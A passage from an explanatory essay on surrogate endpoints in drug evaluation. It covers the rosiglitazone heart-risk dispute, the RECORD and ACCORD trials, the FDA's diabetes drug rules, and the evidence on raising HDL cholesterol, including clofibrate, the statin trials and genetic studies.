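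The raw totals seem to contradict the first of these results, since heart attacks occurred in 0.55% of all patients on rosiglitazone and 0.59% of those in the comparison groups. But adding up the trials breaks the randomization, because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. Suppose a short trial gives a drug to 2,000 people, of whom 6 have heart attacks, and a comparison treatment to 1,000, of whom 2 do. A longer trial gives the drug to 1,000 people, with 20 heart attacks, and the comparison to 2,000, with 30. The drug does worse in both trials, yet the totals are 26 heart attacks per 3,000 people on the drug and 32 per 3,000 on the comparison. Something similar happened with rosiglitazone, where ADOPT, one of the longest trials, supplied 24% of the comparison patients but only 9% of those on the drug. Even so, the crude rate of cardiovascular death was higher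 on rosiglitazone, at 0.25% against 0.18%.

Nissen and Wolski avoided this error with the Peto method, which compares patients only with others in the same trial:

odds ratio = exp[Σ(O − E) ÷ ΣV]

For each trial, O is the number of heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group, and E is the number expected if the trial's heart attacks were split between the two groups in proportion to their size. V is the variance of O − E, which measures how much it would vary by chance. The published interval implies that E totaled about 73 across the trials. The case against the drug therefore rested on about 13 extra heart attacks, and the result would no longer have been statistically significant if a reviewer had reclassified three of the 86 in the rosiglitazone groups as something else. Such mistakes were quite possible because most of the trials had not set out to study the heart, and few had an independent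 committee to check each suspected heart attack. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged both problems.

A trial in which nobody had a heart attack adds nothing to the formula, because O, E and V are all zero. Nissen and Wolski left out six trials that had neither a heart attack nor a cardiovascular death, and critics objected that thousands of patients who took the drug without incident should count. These trials do help estimate how many extra heart attacks the drug causes per thousand patients, and they suggest that the number is small. But they carry almost no information about whether the drug multiplies a patient's risk, because there are no events to compare between the groups.

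In *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) tested how much the results depended on which trials were included and how risk was calculated. When they added 12 eligible trials that had no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, and calculated differences in absolute risk, neither harm was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for heart attack and 0.16 for cardiovascular death). When they instead kept only comparisons in which the groups differed solely in whether they received rosiglitazone, the odds ratios rose and both harms were significant. In those comparisons, the absolute increase in heart attacks was 0.21 percentage points, or one for every 476 patients treated, with a margin of error from one in 244 to one in 10,000.

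Patients in the two groups also dropped out at different rates. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials. In 66% of them, a larger share of patients dropped out of the comparison group than out of the rosiglitazone group. Patients who stay in a trial longer have more time to have a heart attack that the trial records, so a method that ignores time can make the drug look worse than it is. Nearly all of Friedrich and colleagues' estimates still pointed toward cardiac harm, and separate analyses by GSK and the FDA found an increase in ischemic events. The 2007 result was a good reason to suspect rosiglitazone and run a proper trial, but it was too fragile to establish that the drug caused heart attacks.

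### The RECORD trial

The outcome trial that European regulators had requested, RECORD, was already under way. Its 4,447 patients had an average HbA1c of 7.9% despite taking metformin or a sulfonylurea, the two standard types of diabetes pill. The investigators randomly assigned half to add rosiglitazone and the other half to take metformin and a sulfonylurea together. RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that rosiglitazone was not worse than the alternative by more than a set margin. The investigators chose a margin of 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the hazard ratio had to fall below 1.20.

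*Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reported the results after an average of 5.5 years. Cardiovascular death or a hospital stay for a cardiovascular cause occurred in 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on the standard pair, a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), so the trial met its target. Heart failure that led to hospital admission or death occurred in 61 patients on rosiglitazone and 29 on the standard pair, or one extra case for every 385 patients treated for a year. More patients on rosiglitazone died of heart failure, but fewer died of strokes and other vascular causes. Total deaths were 136 on rosiglitazone and 157 on the standard pair. Rosiglitazone also raised the risk of broken bones by 57%, mainly in women and in the arms and lower legs. Average HbA1c after five years was lower on rosiglitazone.

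RECORD was too small to show whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attack. There were 64 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 56 on the standard pair of drugs, a hazard ratio of 1.14 with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase reported in the 2007 meta-analysis. A trial with two equal groups needs about 245 heart attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size, and RECORD had 120. The comparison drugs also make the result harder to interpret. An earlier British trial suggested that metformin protects against heart attacks, so a drug with no effect on the heart could still look worse than metformin.

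Doctors and patients in RECORD also knew which treatment each patient was receiving. A committee that did not know this judged suspected events, but only those that local doctors reported. At an FDA hearing, outside advisers worried that the low number of events reflected poor detection. GSK's funding of the trial did not ease these concerns.

### Restriction in 2010 and reversal in 2013

Regulators had already acted on the meta-analysis. According to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the drug increased cardiac risk, and the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the label that year. In 2010 European regulators suspended rosiglitazone. The FDA kept it on the market but announced on September 23 that it would limit the drug to patients who either were already doing well on it or could not control their glucose with other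 medicines and did not want pioglitazone, a closely related drug. The FDA (2011) estimated that the number of US patients filling prescriptions for rosiglitazone fell from 235,500 in January 2010 to about 119,000 in October. From November 2011, patients could get it only by mail from certified pharmacies.

The preference for pioglitazone had some support from the PROactive trial. Erdmann and colleagues report that more than 5,000 people with diabetes and existing vascular disease took pioglitazone or a placebo for about three years. The main result, which combined a broad range of vascular events and procedures, was not statistically significant (hazard ratio 0.90, 0.80 to 1.02). Deaths, heart attacks and strokes together were 16% lower on pioglitazone, but this was a secondary result, and the drug also caused heart failure. Only rosiglitazone raises LDL cholesterol, but both drugs lower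 glucose through the same receptor, so a doctor cannot use HbA1c to choose between them.

The FDA also required GSK to have RECORD's events judged again. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how a team at Duke University searched the original records by computer and by hand, then reviewed 314 deaths, 1,474 suspected heart attacks and 422 suspected strokes. The team confirmed slightly more heart attacks than before, 68 on rosiglitazone and 60 on the standard pair, but the hazard ratio changed only from 1.14 to 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59). The hazard ratio for death from any cause stayed at 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08).

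This largely answered the charge that the first committee had misjudged its cases, but it could not identify heart attacks that nobody had recorded. The Duke team had complete follow-up on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths for only 83% of patients, and judged the information sufficient for fewer than half of the deaths. GSK paid for this work as well, and members of RECORD's steering committee helped write the paper.

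In November 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes the agency as saying that its concern was "considerably reduced" and that RECORD did not confirm the 2007 signal. That was accurate, but RECORD did not rule out the signal, because its confidence interval still included a risk increase of more than 50%. The FDA ended the remaining safety program in December 2015. By then doctors had newer drugs, and rosiglitazone never regained its popularity.

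### Patient-level data

GSK later let outside researchers analyze individual patients' records instead of trial summaries. A team at Yale used records for 21,156 patients in 33 trials to produce the most detailed analysis so far, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The records listed more heart attacks than the summaries did in 26 of the 29 trials that earlier meta-analyses had also used, and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five.

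Wallach and colleagues' main outcome combined heart attack, heart failure and death, and its odds were 33% higher on rosiglitazone (confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.09 to 1.61). Caffrey's report presented this as a significant rise in the overall risk of heart problems or cardiovascular death. Only heart failure was statistically significant by itself. The odds ratio for heart attack was 1.17, and it fell to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) when the team added trials for which they had only summaries.

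| Outcome | Nissen and Wolski, odds ratio | Home and colleagues (RECORD), hazard ratio | Wallach and colleagues, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | not analyzed | 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27) | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) |
| Heart attack | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) |
| Death from any cause | 1.18 (0.89 to 1.55) | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) | not given as one figure |

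Rosiglitazone is known to cause heart failure. The trials agree on this, pioglitazone has the same effect, and fluid retention explains it. Erdmann and colleagues suggest that this kind of heart failure may be reversible because the drug does not damage the heart muscle, but the extra hospital admissions and heart failure deaths in RECORD show that it can be serious. Whether rosiglitazone also increases heart attacks is contested. The estimates lean toward harm and are all compatible with a rise of 10% or 20%, but the two later analyses are also compatible with no rise. The studies did not show higher total mortality, and in RECORD slightly fewer patients died on rosiglitazone than on the standard drugs. Rosiglitazone improved HbA1c but caused heart failure, and the studies did not show the gain in survival or heart health that patients might have expected from better glucose control.

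### Outcome trials for new diabetes drugs

In December 2008, at the height of the dispute, the FDA began requiring companies that develop diabetes drugs to show that their drugs did not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably. It still accepted HbA1c as evidence that a drug worked. The upper end of the confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 in the longer run. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, a trial needs about 460 cardiovascular events to have an 80% chance of meeting the stricter limit. If 3% of patients have an event each year, the trial must follow about 15,000 patients for one year or 5,000 for three.

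Rosiglitazone itself would have passed the FDA's test. Philip Home, who led RECORD, told Medical Economics that the trial's confidence interval stayed within 20%, while the FDA allowed 30%. The test focused on ischemic events such as heart attacks and strokes, so a drug could double the rate of heart failure and still pass. Something similar happened with saxagliptin, a drug from a newer class. *Saxagliptin and cardiovascular outcomes in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2013) reports that the drug improved glucose control and left the rate of ischemic events unchanged, but increased hospital admissions for heart failure. Sitagliptin, from the same class, had no such effect. *Effect of sitagliptin on cardiovascular outcomes in type 2 diabetes* (2015) reports hazard ratios of 0.98 for the main cardiovascular outcome and 1.00 for heart failure admissions.

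The companies had designed these trials to rule out harm, but some found large benefits. SGLT2 inhibitors lower glucose by stopping the kidneys from reabsorbing it, so it leaves the body in urine. In 2015 an outcome trial of one of them, empagliflozin, found that it reduced heart failure, a secondary outcome. Manufacturers then tested SGLT2 inhibitors as treatments for heart failure, and the first of these trials, DAPA-HF, reported a benefit in 2019. Participants without diabetes benefited too, so lower glucose cannot be the main explanation. Trials of another class, the GLP-1 receptor agonists, also found protection for the heart. Rosiglitazone, saxagliptin and empagliflozin all lower glucose, so a regulator with only HbA1c results could not have known that the first two cause heart failure and the third prevents it.

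In March 2020 the FDA proposed to replace the 2008 rule. The Pharma Letter's *FDA updates guidance for type 2 diabetes meds* (2020) explains that the new draft no longer asks every company to rule out a fixed degree of ischemic risk. Instead, it asks for a broader assessment of safety before approval, with more older patients and more people with chronic kidney disease, who are more vulnerable to side effects. This corrects the old rule's narrow focus on ischemia and spares companies a very expensive trial for drugs that are unlikely to cause heart attacks. But it removes the obligation that led companies to discover that SGLT2 inhibitors benefit the heart. In May 2026 the FDA's website still listed the guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), as a draft.

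## Aiming for normal blood glucose: the ACCORD trial

The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) trial tested whether aiming for normal blood glucose helps patients, whichever drugs doctors use. Rosiglitazone's effect on the heart can't settle that question, because the problem might be limited to that drug. In ACCORD, doctors aimed for a normal HbA1c in half the patients and could use any combination of drugs to reach it. The trial therefore assigned these patients a target, much like the glucose range that developers set for an AI system that doses insulin. More patients died in the group with the lower target, and researchers have not found a single drug or side effect that accounts for the additional deaths.

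There were good reasons to expect a benefit. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) cites observational studies in which each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events, a 12 to 14% higher risk of death and a 37% higher risk of eye disease or kidney failure. Some guidelines already recommended near-normal levels for selected patients. Hoogwerf, an ACCORD investigator, recalls in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* (2008) that most people expected a modest benefit or, at worst, none.

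There had been warnings, though. In a US trial of the 1970s, cardiovascular events and deaths were about twice as common on tolbutamide, a sulfonylurea, as on placebo (25 against 12 per 1,000 patients a year), while patients on insulin did no worse than those on placebo. Because high glucose often occurs with other risk factors, Hoogwerf asks whether it causes harm itself or just "runs in bad company".

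### Design and results

Between 2001 and 2005, investigators at 77 centers in the United States and Canada enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes. Their average age was 62 and their median HbA1c was 8.1%. About a third had already had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, and the rest were at high risk of one. The investigators randomly assigned each patient to intensive treatment, with a target HbA1c below 6.0%, or to standard treatment, with a target of 7.0 to 7.9%.

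Patients in the intensive group saw their doctors every month at first and then every two months, compared with every four months in the standard group. Their doctors changed a drug or a dose an average of 4.4 times a year, compared with 2.0 times in the standard group. After a year, the median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group, and both medians stayed at about those levels. More than three-quarters of the intensive group were still above their target.

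In January 2008 the trial's safety board recommended ending intensive treatment 17 months early. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). That is one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively over that time. The main outcome was the first occurrence of a nonfatal heart attack, nonfatal stroke or cardiovascular death. It occurred in 352 patients on intensive treatment and 371 on standard treatment, a hazard ratio of 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04).

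The combined outcome hid two opposite effects. The intensive group had fewer nonfatal heart attacks than the comparison group (186 against 235) but more cardiovascular deaths (135 against 94). Because the combined outcome counts a nonfatal heart attack the same as a death, it can look slightly favorable even when more patients die. The main outcome of an outcome trial can therefore mislead too, even though each of its parts matters to patients.

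The observational studies were badly wrong about deaths. If an extra point of HbA1c raised the risk of death by about 13%, the 1.1-point gap between the groups should have reduced deaths from 203 to about 177. The same reasoning predicts a hazard ratio of about 0.83 for cardiovascular events, which is compatible with the observed 0.90. Lower glucose may well have prevented some heart attacks, as the observational studies suggested, while something else about the treatment killed more people than the lower glucose saved.

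### Hypoglycemia, drugs and speed

Hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood glucose, was the obvious possible cause of the extra deaths. A severe episode can cause confusion, seizures or coma, and the body's hormonal response to it may disturb the heart's rhythm. Each year 3.1% of the intensive group had an episode that needed medical help, compared with 1.0% of the standard group.

Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*, found that patients who had needed anyone's help with an episode were more likely to die, in both groups. In the intensive group, 2.8% of them died each year, against 1.2% of the other patients. In the standard group the rates were 3.7% and 1.0%. To estimate how many deaths these episodes might explain, Bonds and colleagues used the formula

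share of deaths = v(RR − 1) ÷ [v(RR − 1) + 1]

where v is the proportion of patients who had an episode and RR is their risk of death relative to everyone else's. In the intensive group, 16% had an episode and their relative risk was about 1.4. The formula attributes roughly 6% of the group's deaths to hypoglycemia, or 15 people. Bonds and colleagues put the figure for the standard group at 10. Hypoglycemia would then explain only five of the 57 excess deaths in their analysis, and perhaps fewer, since frail patients are more prone both to severe episodes and to dying.

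This estimate covers only the episodes that patients reported. Doctors rarely have a glucose reading from the time of death, so they can easily miss hypoglycemia as the cause when somebody dies alone at night. *Antidiabetic pharmacotherapy and anamnestic hypoglycemia in a large cohort* points out that 19 of the 41 excess cardiovascular deaths were "unexpected or presumed" cardiovascular deaths, and hypoglycemia could have caused some of them. But even if it caused all 19, most of the trial's excess deaths would remain unexplained.

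Particular drugs are harder to rule out. According to Hoogwerf, 91% of the intensive group took rosiglitazone at some point, compared with 58% of the standard group, but the investigators found no link between the excess deaths and rosiglitazone or any other drug or combination. Rosiglitazone's best-established harm is heart failure, which killed 23 patients in the intensive group and 16 in the standard group, so heart failure could account for only a small part of the difference in deaths. But the analyses were weak, because only about 450 intensively treated patients never took rosiglitazone, too few for a useful comparison, and doctors had chosen each patient's drugs according to how the patient was doing. Gerstein and colleagues acknowledged that such analyses were unlikely to identify or exclude a cause, and that they could not exclude an interaction between several drugs at high doses.

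Doctors had also lowered glucose quickly. In the first four months, HbA1c fell by about 1.4 points in the intensive group and 0.6 in the standard group. If the speed of the fall were dangerous, patients with the largest early falls should have died at the highest rate. Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found no such pattern. Among intensively treated patients, the risk of death seemed highest in those whose HbA1c had barely fallen in the first year. Death rates in the two groups were also about the same for the first two years, and in the third year the intensive group's rate was double the standard group's.

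Hoogwerf considers two other possible explanations for the deaths. One is weight gain, which averaged 3.5 kg over three years in the intensive group and 0.4 kg in the standard group, but early analyses did not link it to the deaths. The other is the strain of following a complicated regimen while doctors keep saying one's results are too high. The trial did not measure this strain.

### Patients whose HbA1c stayed high

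Riddle and colleagues found that, within the intensive group, each extra percentage point of average HbA1c went with a 66% higher risk of death. The intensive group's risk exceeded the standard group's only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. These results surprised many people who had assumed that very low glucose was killing patients. Riddle and colleagues concluded that low HbA1c was unlikely to be the main cause of the deaths.

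This result does not prove that intensive treatment is safe for anyone who responds to it, because patients were not randomly assigned to respond. In the standard group, nearly everyone had an HbA1c above 7% because that was the target. In the intensive group, the patients above 7% were those whose glucose stayed high despite months of treatment, or who had not taken their drugs, and they may have been sicker to begin with.

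A made-up example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose 60% of patients respond easily to treatment, and that under standard care 3% of them die, compared with 6% of the others, for an overall death rate of 4.2%. If intensive treatment adds one percentage point to everyone's risk, 4% of the responders and 7% of the others will die. Compared with the standard group's 4.2%, intensive treatment looks harmless for the responders and dangerous for the others, although it did the same harm to both. Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what the investigators had recorded, and they advised caution. CAST had the same problem, since patients whose irregular heartbeats were easy to suppress lived longer even though the drugs were dangerous for them.

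In an editorial reported by Kalvaitis, Edward Boyko of the University of Washington suggested that the harm might come from continuing intensive treatment in patients whose glucose does not improve. A doctor with a fixed target responds to a high reading by adding a drug or raising the dose, so the patients who benefit least receive the most treatment. These patients may also be more exposed to side effects. *The effects of baseline characteristics, glycaemia treatment approach, and glycated haemoglobin concentration* (Miller, Bonds and colleagues, 2010) found that patients with poorer glucose control had more severe hypoglycemia in both groups. Boyko's explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a trial that randomly assigned non-responders to continue or ease off intensive treatment.

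A later reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusts the ACCORD data for patients who switched treatment and reports that intensive treatment reduced deaths rather than increasing them. Unlike the original comparison, this method assumes that the researchers measured every important reason why patients switched, which is doubtful when sick patients and their doctors are making the decisions.

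### ADVANCE and VADT

Two other large trials tested intensive glucose control at about the same time. ADVANCE used gliclazide, another sulfonylurea, plus whatever else a patient needed to reach an HbA1c of 6.5% or less. The Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT) enrolled US military veterans with poorly controlled diabetes, nearly all men. Most of the figures below come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, which compares the trials, and from Hoogwerf. The ADVANCE figures for hypoglycemia are from *Hypoglycaemia, Abnormal Lipids, and Cardiovascular Disease among Chinese with Type 2 Diabetes*.

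| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c reached, intensive and standard | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Severe hypoglycemia, intensive and standard | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.5% | 21.1% and 9.9% |
| Death from any cause, intensive compared with standard | 22% higher (hazard ratio 1.22, 1.01 to 1.46) | 7% lower (hazard ratio 0.93, 0.83 to 1.06) | 6.5% higher (not significant) |

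ADVANCE is the strongest evidence that an HbA1c of 6.4% is not deadly in itself, since its patients reached the same level as ACCORD's without extra deaths. The ADVANCE patients had started almost a percentage point lower, so they needed a smaller fall, and they had far less severe hypoglycemia. VADT had the most hypoglycemia of the three trials but was much too small to settle whether intensive treatment raised mortality.

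Chance may also have exaggerated the harm in ACCORD, whose confidence interval only just excludes no effect. If the intensive strategies in ACCORD and ADVANCE had the same true effect on deaths, a gap this wide between their results would arise about once in 60 pairs of trials. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a hazard ratio for death of about 1.01. So the trials do not show that intensive control increases deaths in general, though ACCORD's strategy probably did in patients like those it enrolled. None of the three trials showed that aiming for lower blood glucose saved lives.

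### Long-term follow-up

Intensive treatment might still help later, since damage to arteries builds up over decades. The best evidence comes from the United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS), which began in 1977 and enrolled newly diagnosed patients. *Clinical implications of cardiovascular outcome trials in type 2 diabetes* reports that intensive treatment with insulin or a sulfonylurea reduced small-vessel complications over the first ten years but had no clear effect on the large arteries. The difference in glucose between the groups disappeared soon afterward, but after another ten years the intensive group had 15% fewer heart attacks and 13% fewer deaths. Researchers call this delayed benefit a legacy effect.

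ACCORD's patients had had diabetes for an average of ten years when they joined, and they showed no such legacy effect. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) followed 8,601 of them for a median of nearly nine years from the start of the trial. Total deaths no longer differed significantly between the groups. Cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher in the intensive group (hazard ratio 1.20, 1.03 to 1.39), down from 49% higher during the treatment period.

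Reaven, Emanuele and colleagues (2019), in *Intensive Glucose Control in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, found that veterans in the intensive group of VADT had 17% fewer major cardiovascular events for as long as their HbA1c stayed lower than the standard group's. The benefit disappeared once HbA1c had evened out at around 8% in both groups. After 15 years, intensive treatment had not measurably reduced deaths (hazard ratio 1.02, 0.88 to 1.18). Patients rated their quality of life at 63.8 out of 100 in the intensive group and 62.2 in the standard group, less than the five-point difference that the investigators considered meaningful.

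Intensive control did slow diabetic retinopathy in ACCORD, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Photographs taken eight years after patients joined still showed less progression in the intensive group, long after the groups' HbA1c had become similar. In ADVANCE, intensive control helped the kidneys, mostly because fewer patients lost large amounts of protein in their urine. Changes in retinal photographs and urine protein are early signs of damage, but patients care more about keeping their sight and staying off dialysis. *Association Between Obesity and Microvascular Diseases in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* notes that intensive treatment in ACCORD did not reduce advanced measures of small-vessel disease. These complications develop slowly, so a few years may be too short to see such an effect.

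Glucose control is therefore worthwhile up to a point that depends on the patient. Someone newly diagnosed at 50 has decades in which to benefit from healthier eyes and kidneys. An 80-year-old with heart disease may not live long enough to benefit, but could have a hypoglycemic episode next week, fall and break a hip.

### HbA1c as a target for clinics

Health systems had meanwhile begun to judge doctors by their patients' HbA1c. Shortly before ACCORD reported, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates US health plans, adopted the share of diabetic patients with an HbA1c below 7% as a measure of quality. After the trial, the committee limited this measure to younger patients without cardiovascular disease or certain other serious conditions, and added a measure with a threshold of 8%. Britain's pay-for-performance scheme for family doctors instead lowered its strictest threshold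 from 7.5% to 7.0% in 2009, a year after ACCORD stopped, but returned to 7.5% in 2011. In 2019 it added a much looser threshold for frail patients.

Hoogwerf thought it was too early to change targets because of ACCORD, since no professional body had recommended a level as low as the trial's 6.0% target. He was right that ACCORD did not test a target of 7%. But a clinic paid for readings below 7% has a reason to push patients, including those with heart disease, below the range ACCORD's standard group aimed for.

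A threshold also directs effort to the wrong patients. A clinic gets credit for lowering one patient's HbA1c from 7.1% to 6.9%, but none for lowering another's from 11% to 8.5%. If the observational figure of 37% per point is causal, the first change reduces the risk of eye disease or kidney failure by about 6%, while the second reduces it by more than half.

Guidelines now give doctors and patients more discretion. The American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards recommend an HbA1c below 7% for many adults, or lower if the patient can reach it safely. For older people, the goal is below 7.0 to 7.5% if they are in good health, and below 8% if they have several chronic illnesses or some cognitive impairment. For people in very poor health, the association advises doctors not to rely on HbA1c, and to concentrate on avoiding hypoglycemia and the symptoms of high glucose, such as thirst and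 frequent urination.

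## Raising HDL cholesterol: torcetrapib and later drugs

Torcetrapib, a drug Pfizer developed to prevent heart disease, raised HDL ("good") cholesterol and lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol, but it increased deaths. LDL cholesterol is one of the best-supported surrogates in medicine, so reliance on a doubtful marker does not fully explain the failure.

Cholesterol is a fatty substance that does not dissolve in blood, so it travels inside particles called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) delivers it to the body's tissues. Some LDL particles lodge in artery walls and help form plaques, deposits that can rupture and cause a heart attack. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) picks up cholesterol from the tissues, including artery walls, and carries it back toward the liver. Standard blood tests measure how much cholesterol each kind of particle carries.

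People with low HDL have more heart disease. In older American cohort studies, each extra mg/dL of HDL went with a 2 to 3% lower risk. But low HDL is also common among people who smoke, exercise little or have type 2 diabetes, and it tends to accompany high levels of triglycerides, another blood fat. Alcohol can distort the comparison in the other direction because drinking raises HDL. Some studies have found higher death rates among people with very high HDL, which NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) attributed to alcohol in an analysis presented in August. The company is developing a drug that raises HDL, so it has an interest in that explanation.

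### Clofibrate and the first statins

Doctors were lowering cholesterol long before anyone tried to raise HDL. In the 1960s the World Health Organization began a trial of clofibrate in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague. About 10,000 middle-aged men with high cholesterol and no known heart disease took either clofibrate or capsules of olive oil for about five years. Clofibrate lowered cholesterol by about 9% and nonfatal heart attacks by about a quarter. But the age-adjusted death rate was 5.70% on clofibrate and 3.96% on olive oil, or one extra death for every 57 men treated. Most of the extra deaths had noncardiovascular causes, including cancer, pancreatitis and complications of gallbladder surgery. Clofibrate sends more cholesterol into the bile, where it can form gallstones, but this explains only some of the extra deaths. The excess largely disappeared after the men stopped taking the drug.

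The Coronary Drug Project, a US trial in heart attack survivors, did not find the same harm. Over five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate died, compared with 20.9% on placebo. Among men on clofibrate, about 15% of those who took their capsules reliably died, compared with 25% of the others. The difference was similar on placebo, at 15% and 28%, so it was not evidence that clofibrate helped. The reliable men were at lower risk whichever capsules they took, like the CAST patients whose irregular heartbeats were easy to suppress.

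After the WHO trial, some doctors suspected that low cholesterol was itself dangerous. Statins, which block an enzyme the liver needs to make cholesterol, made it possible to test this. The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study reported in 1994 on 4,444 people with angina or a previous heart attack. Simvastatin lowered total cholesterol by 25% and LDL by 35%. After a median of 5.4 years, 182 patients on simvastatin had died, compared with 256 on placebo, a relative risk of 0.70 (95% CI 0.58 to 0.85). The two groups had about the same number of deaths from noncardiovascular causes.

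These patients were much sicker than the men in the WHO trial, and their cholesterol fell much further. Both differences favor the statin, because a drug's effect on deaths has two parts:

net deaths prevented = deaths prevented through the marker − deaths caused in other ways

Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of coronary deaths by lowering cholesterol but has an off-target effect that kills 5 in 1,000 people. In a group where 80 in 1,000 would otherwise die of coronary disease, it prevents 16 deaths and causes 5. In a group where 10 in 1,000 would, it prevents 2 and still causes 5. A drug can therefore reduce deaths among heart patients but increase them among healthier people, even if it changes the marker equally in both groups.

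The West of Scotland trial of pravastatin, another statin, is a fairer comparison with clofibrate. It enrolled 6,595 middle-aged men with high cholesterol who had never had a heart attack. Pravastatin lowered cholesterol by 20% and coronary events by 31%. Deaths were 22% lower, which just missed statistical significance, and noncardiovascular deaths did not increase. Low cholesterol is therefore unlikely to have caused the deaths on clofibrate, since pravastatin lowered cholesterol about twice as much.

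Pooled analyses of later statin trials found that major vascular events fall by about 22% for each 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) drop in LDL. Ezetimibe, which blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut, and PCSK9 inhibitors, which help the liver remove LDL from the blood, then reduced events roughly in line with their effect on LDL. Evidence from drugs that work in different ways is a large part of the case for LDL as a validated surrogate.

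### Genetic tests of whether a marker is a cause

No drug available in the 1990s raised HDL without changing much else, but some people inherit gene variants that do. Chance largely determines which version of a gene a child receives from each parent, so people with an HDL-raising variant should smoke, drink and exercise about as much as everyone else. If HDL protects the heart, they should have fewer heart attacks. Comparing the two groups in this way is called Mendelian randomization, and it resembles a randomized trial that begins at conception. The method works only if the variant does not affect heart disease in some other way.

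In 2012 a team led by Benjamin Voight and Sekar Kathiresan applied it to a variant in the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers had about 5 mg/dL more HDL cholesterol, or 0.3 of a standard deviation, while their other blood fats were similar. In observational data an increase of one standard deviation went with an odds ratio of 0.62 for heart attack. If HDL caused that difference, the expected odds ratio for carriers would be

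0.62^0.3 ≈ 0.87

The team compared about 21,000 people who had had a heart attack with 95,000 who had not. The odds ratio for carriers was 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11), so a lifetime of higher HDL had given them no measurable benefit. A second test combined 14 variants and found an odds ratio of 0.93 per standard deviation of genetically higher HDL, though the interval of 0.68 to 1.26 does not rule out a modest benefit. The same approach showed that each standard deviation of genetically higher LDL more than doubled the odds of a heart attack, which agrees with the statin trials. *Obicetrapib or Ezetimibe for Primary Hypercholesterolaemia and Mixed Dyslipideamia* (2024), a briefing from NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, likewise describes LDL as a cause of heart disease and not merely a sign of risk.

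One rare genetic variant even raises both HDL cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. It disables the receptor through which the liver takes cholesterol from HDL, so cholesterol accumulates in the blood. A high HDL reading can therefore mean that the liver isn't taking up cholesterol properly. The usual test measures how much cholesterol HDL is carrying at that moment, which may indicate little about how much is leaving the arteries.

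Genetic evidence has limits too. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle whose level depends mostly on genes, and people who inherit high levels have more heart disease. Pelacarsen was the first drug aimed at Lp(a) to complete an outcome trial, Lp(a)HORIZON. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a), and that the drug did not significantly reduce cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent coronary procedures taken together. The drug did lower Lp(a), by an average of 78% (American Heart Association, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*, 2026). A gene acts for decades before a first heart attack, but these patients started treatment when their arteries were already diseased. The genetic studies may have been right about lifelong exposure but a poor guide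 to the effect of several years of treatment in late middle age.

Genetic studies of HDL also cannot show a drug's other effects. Even a perfect study could not have shown that torcetrapib would raise blood pressure.

### The ILLUMINATE trial

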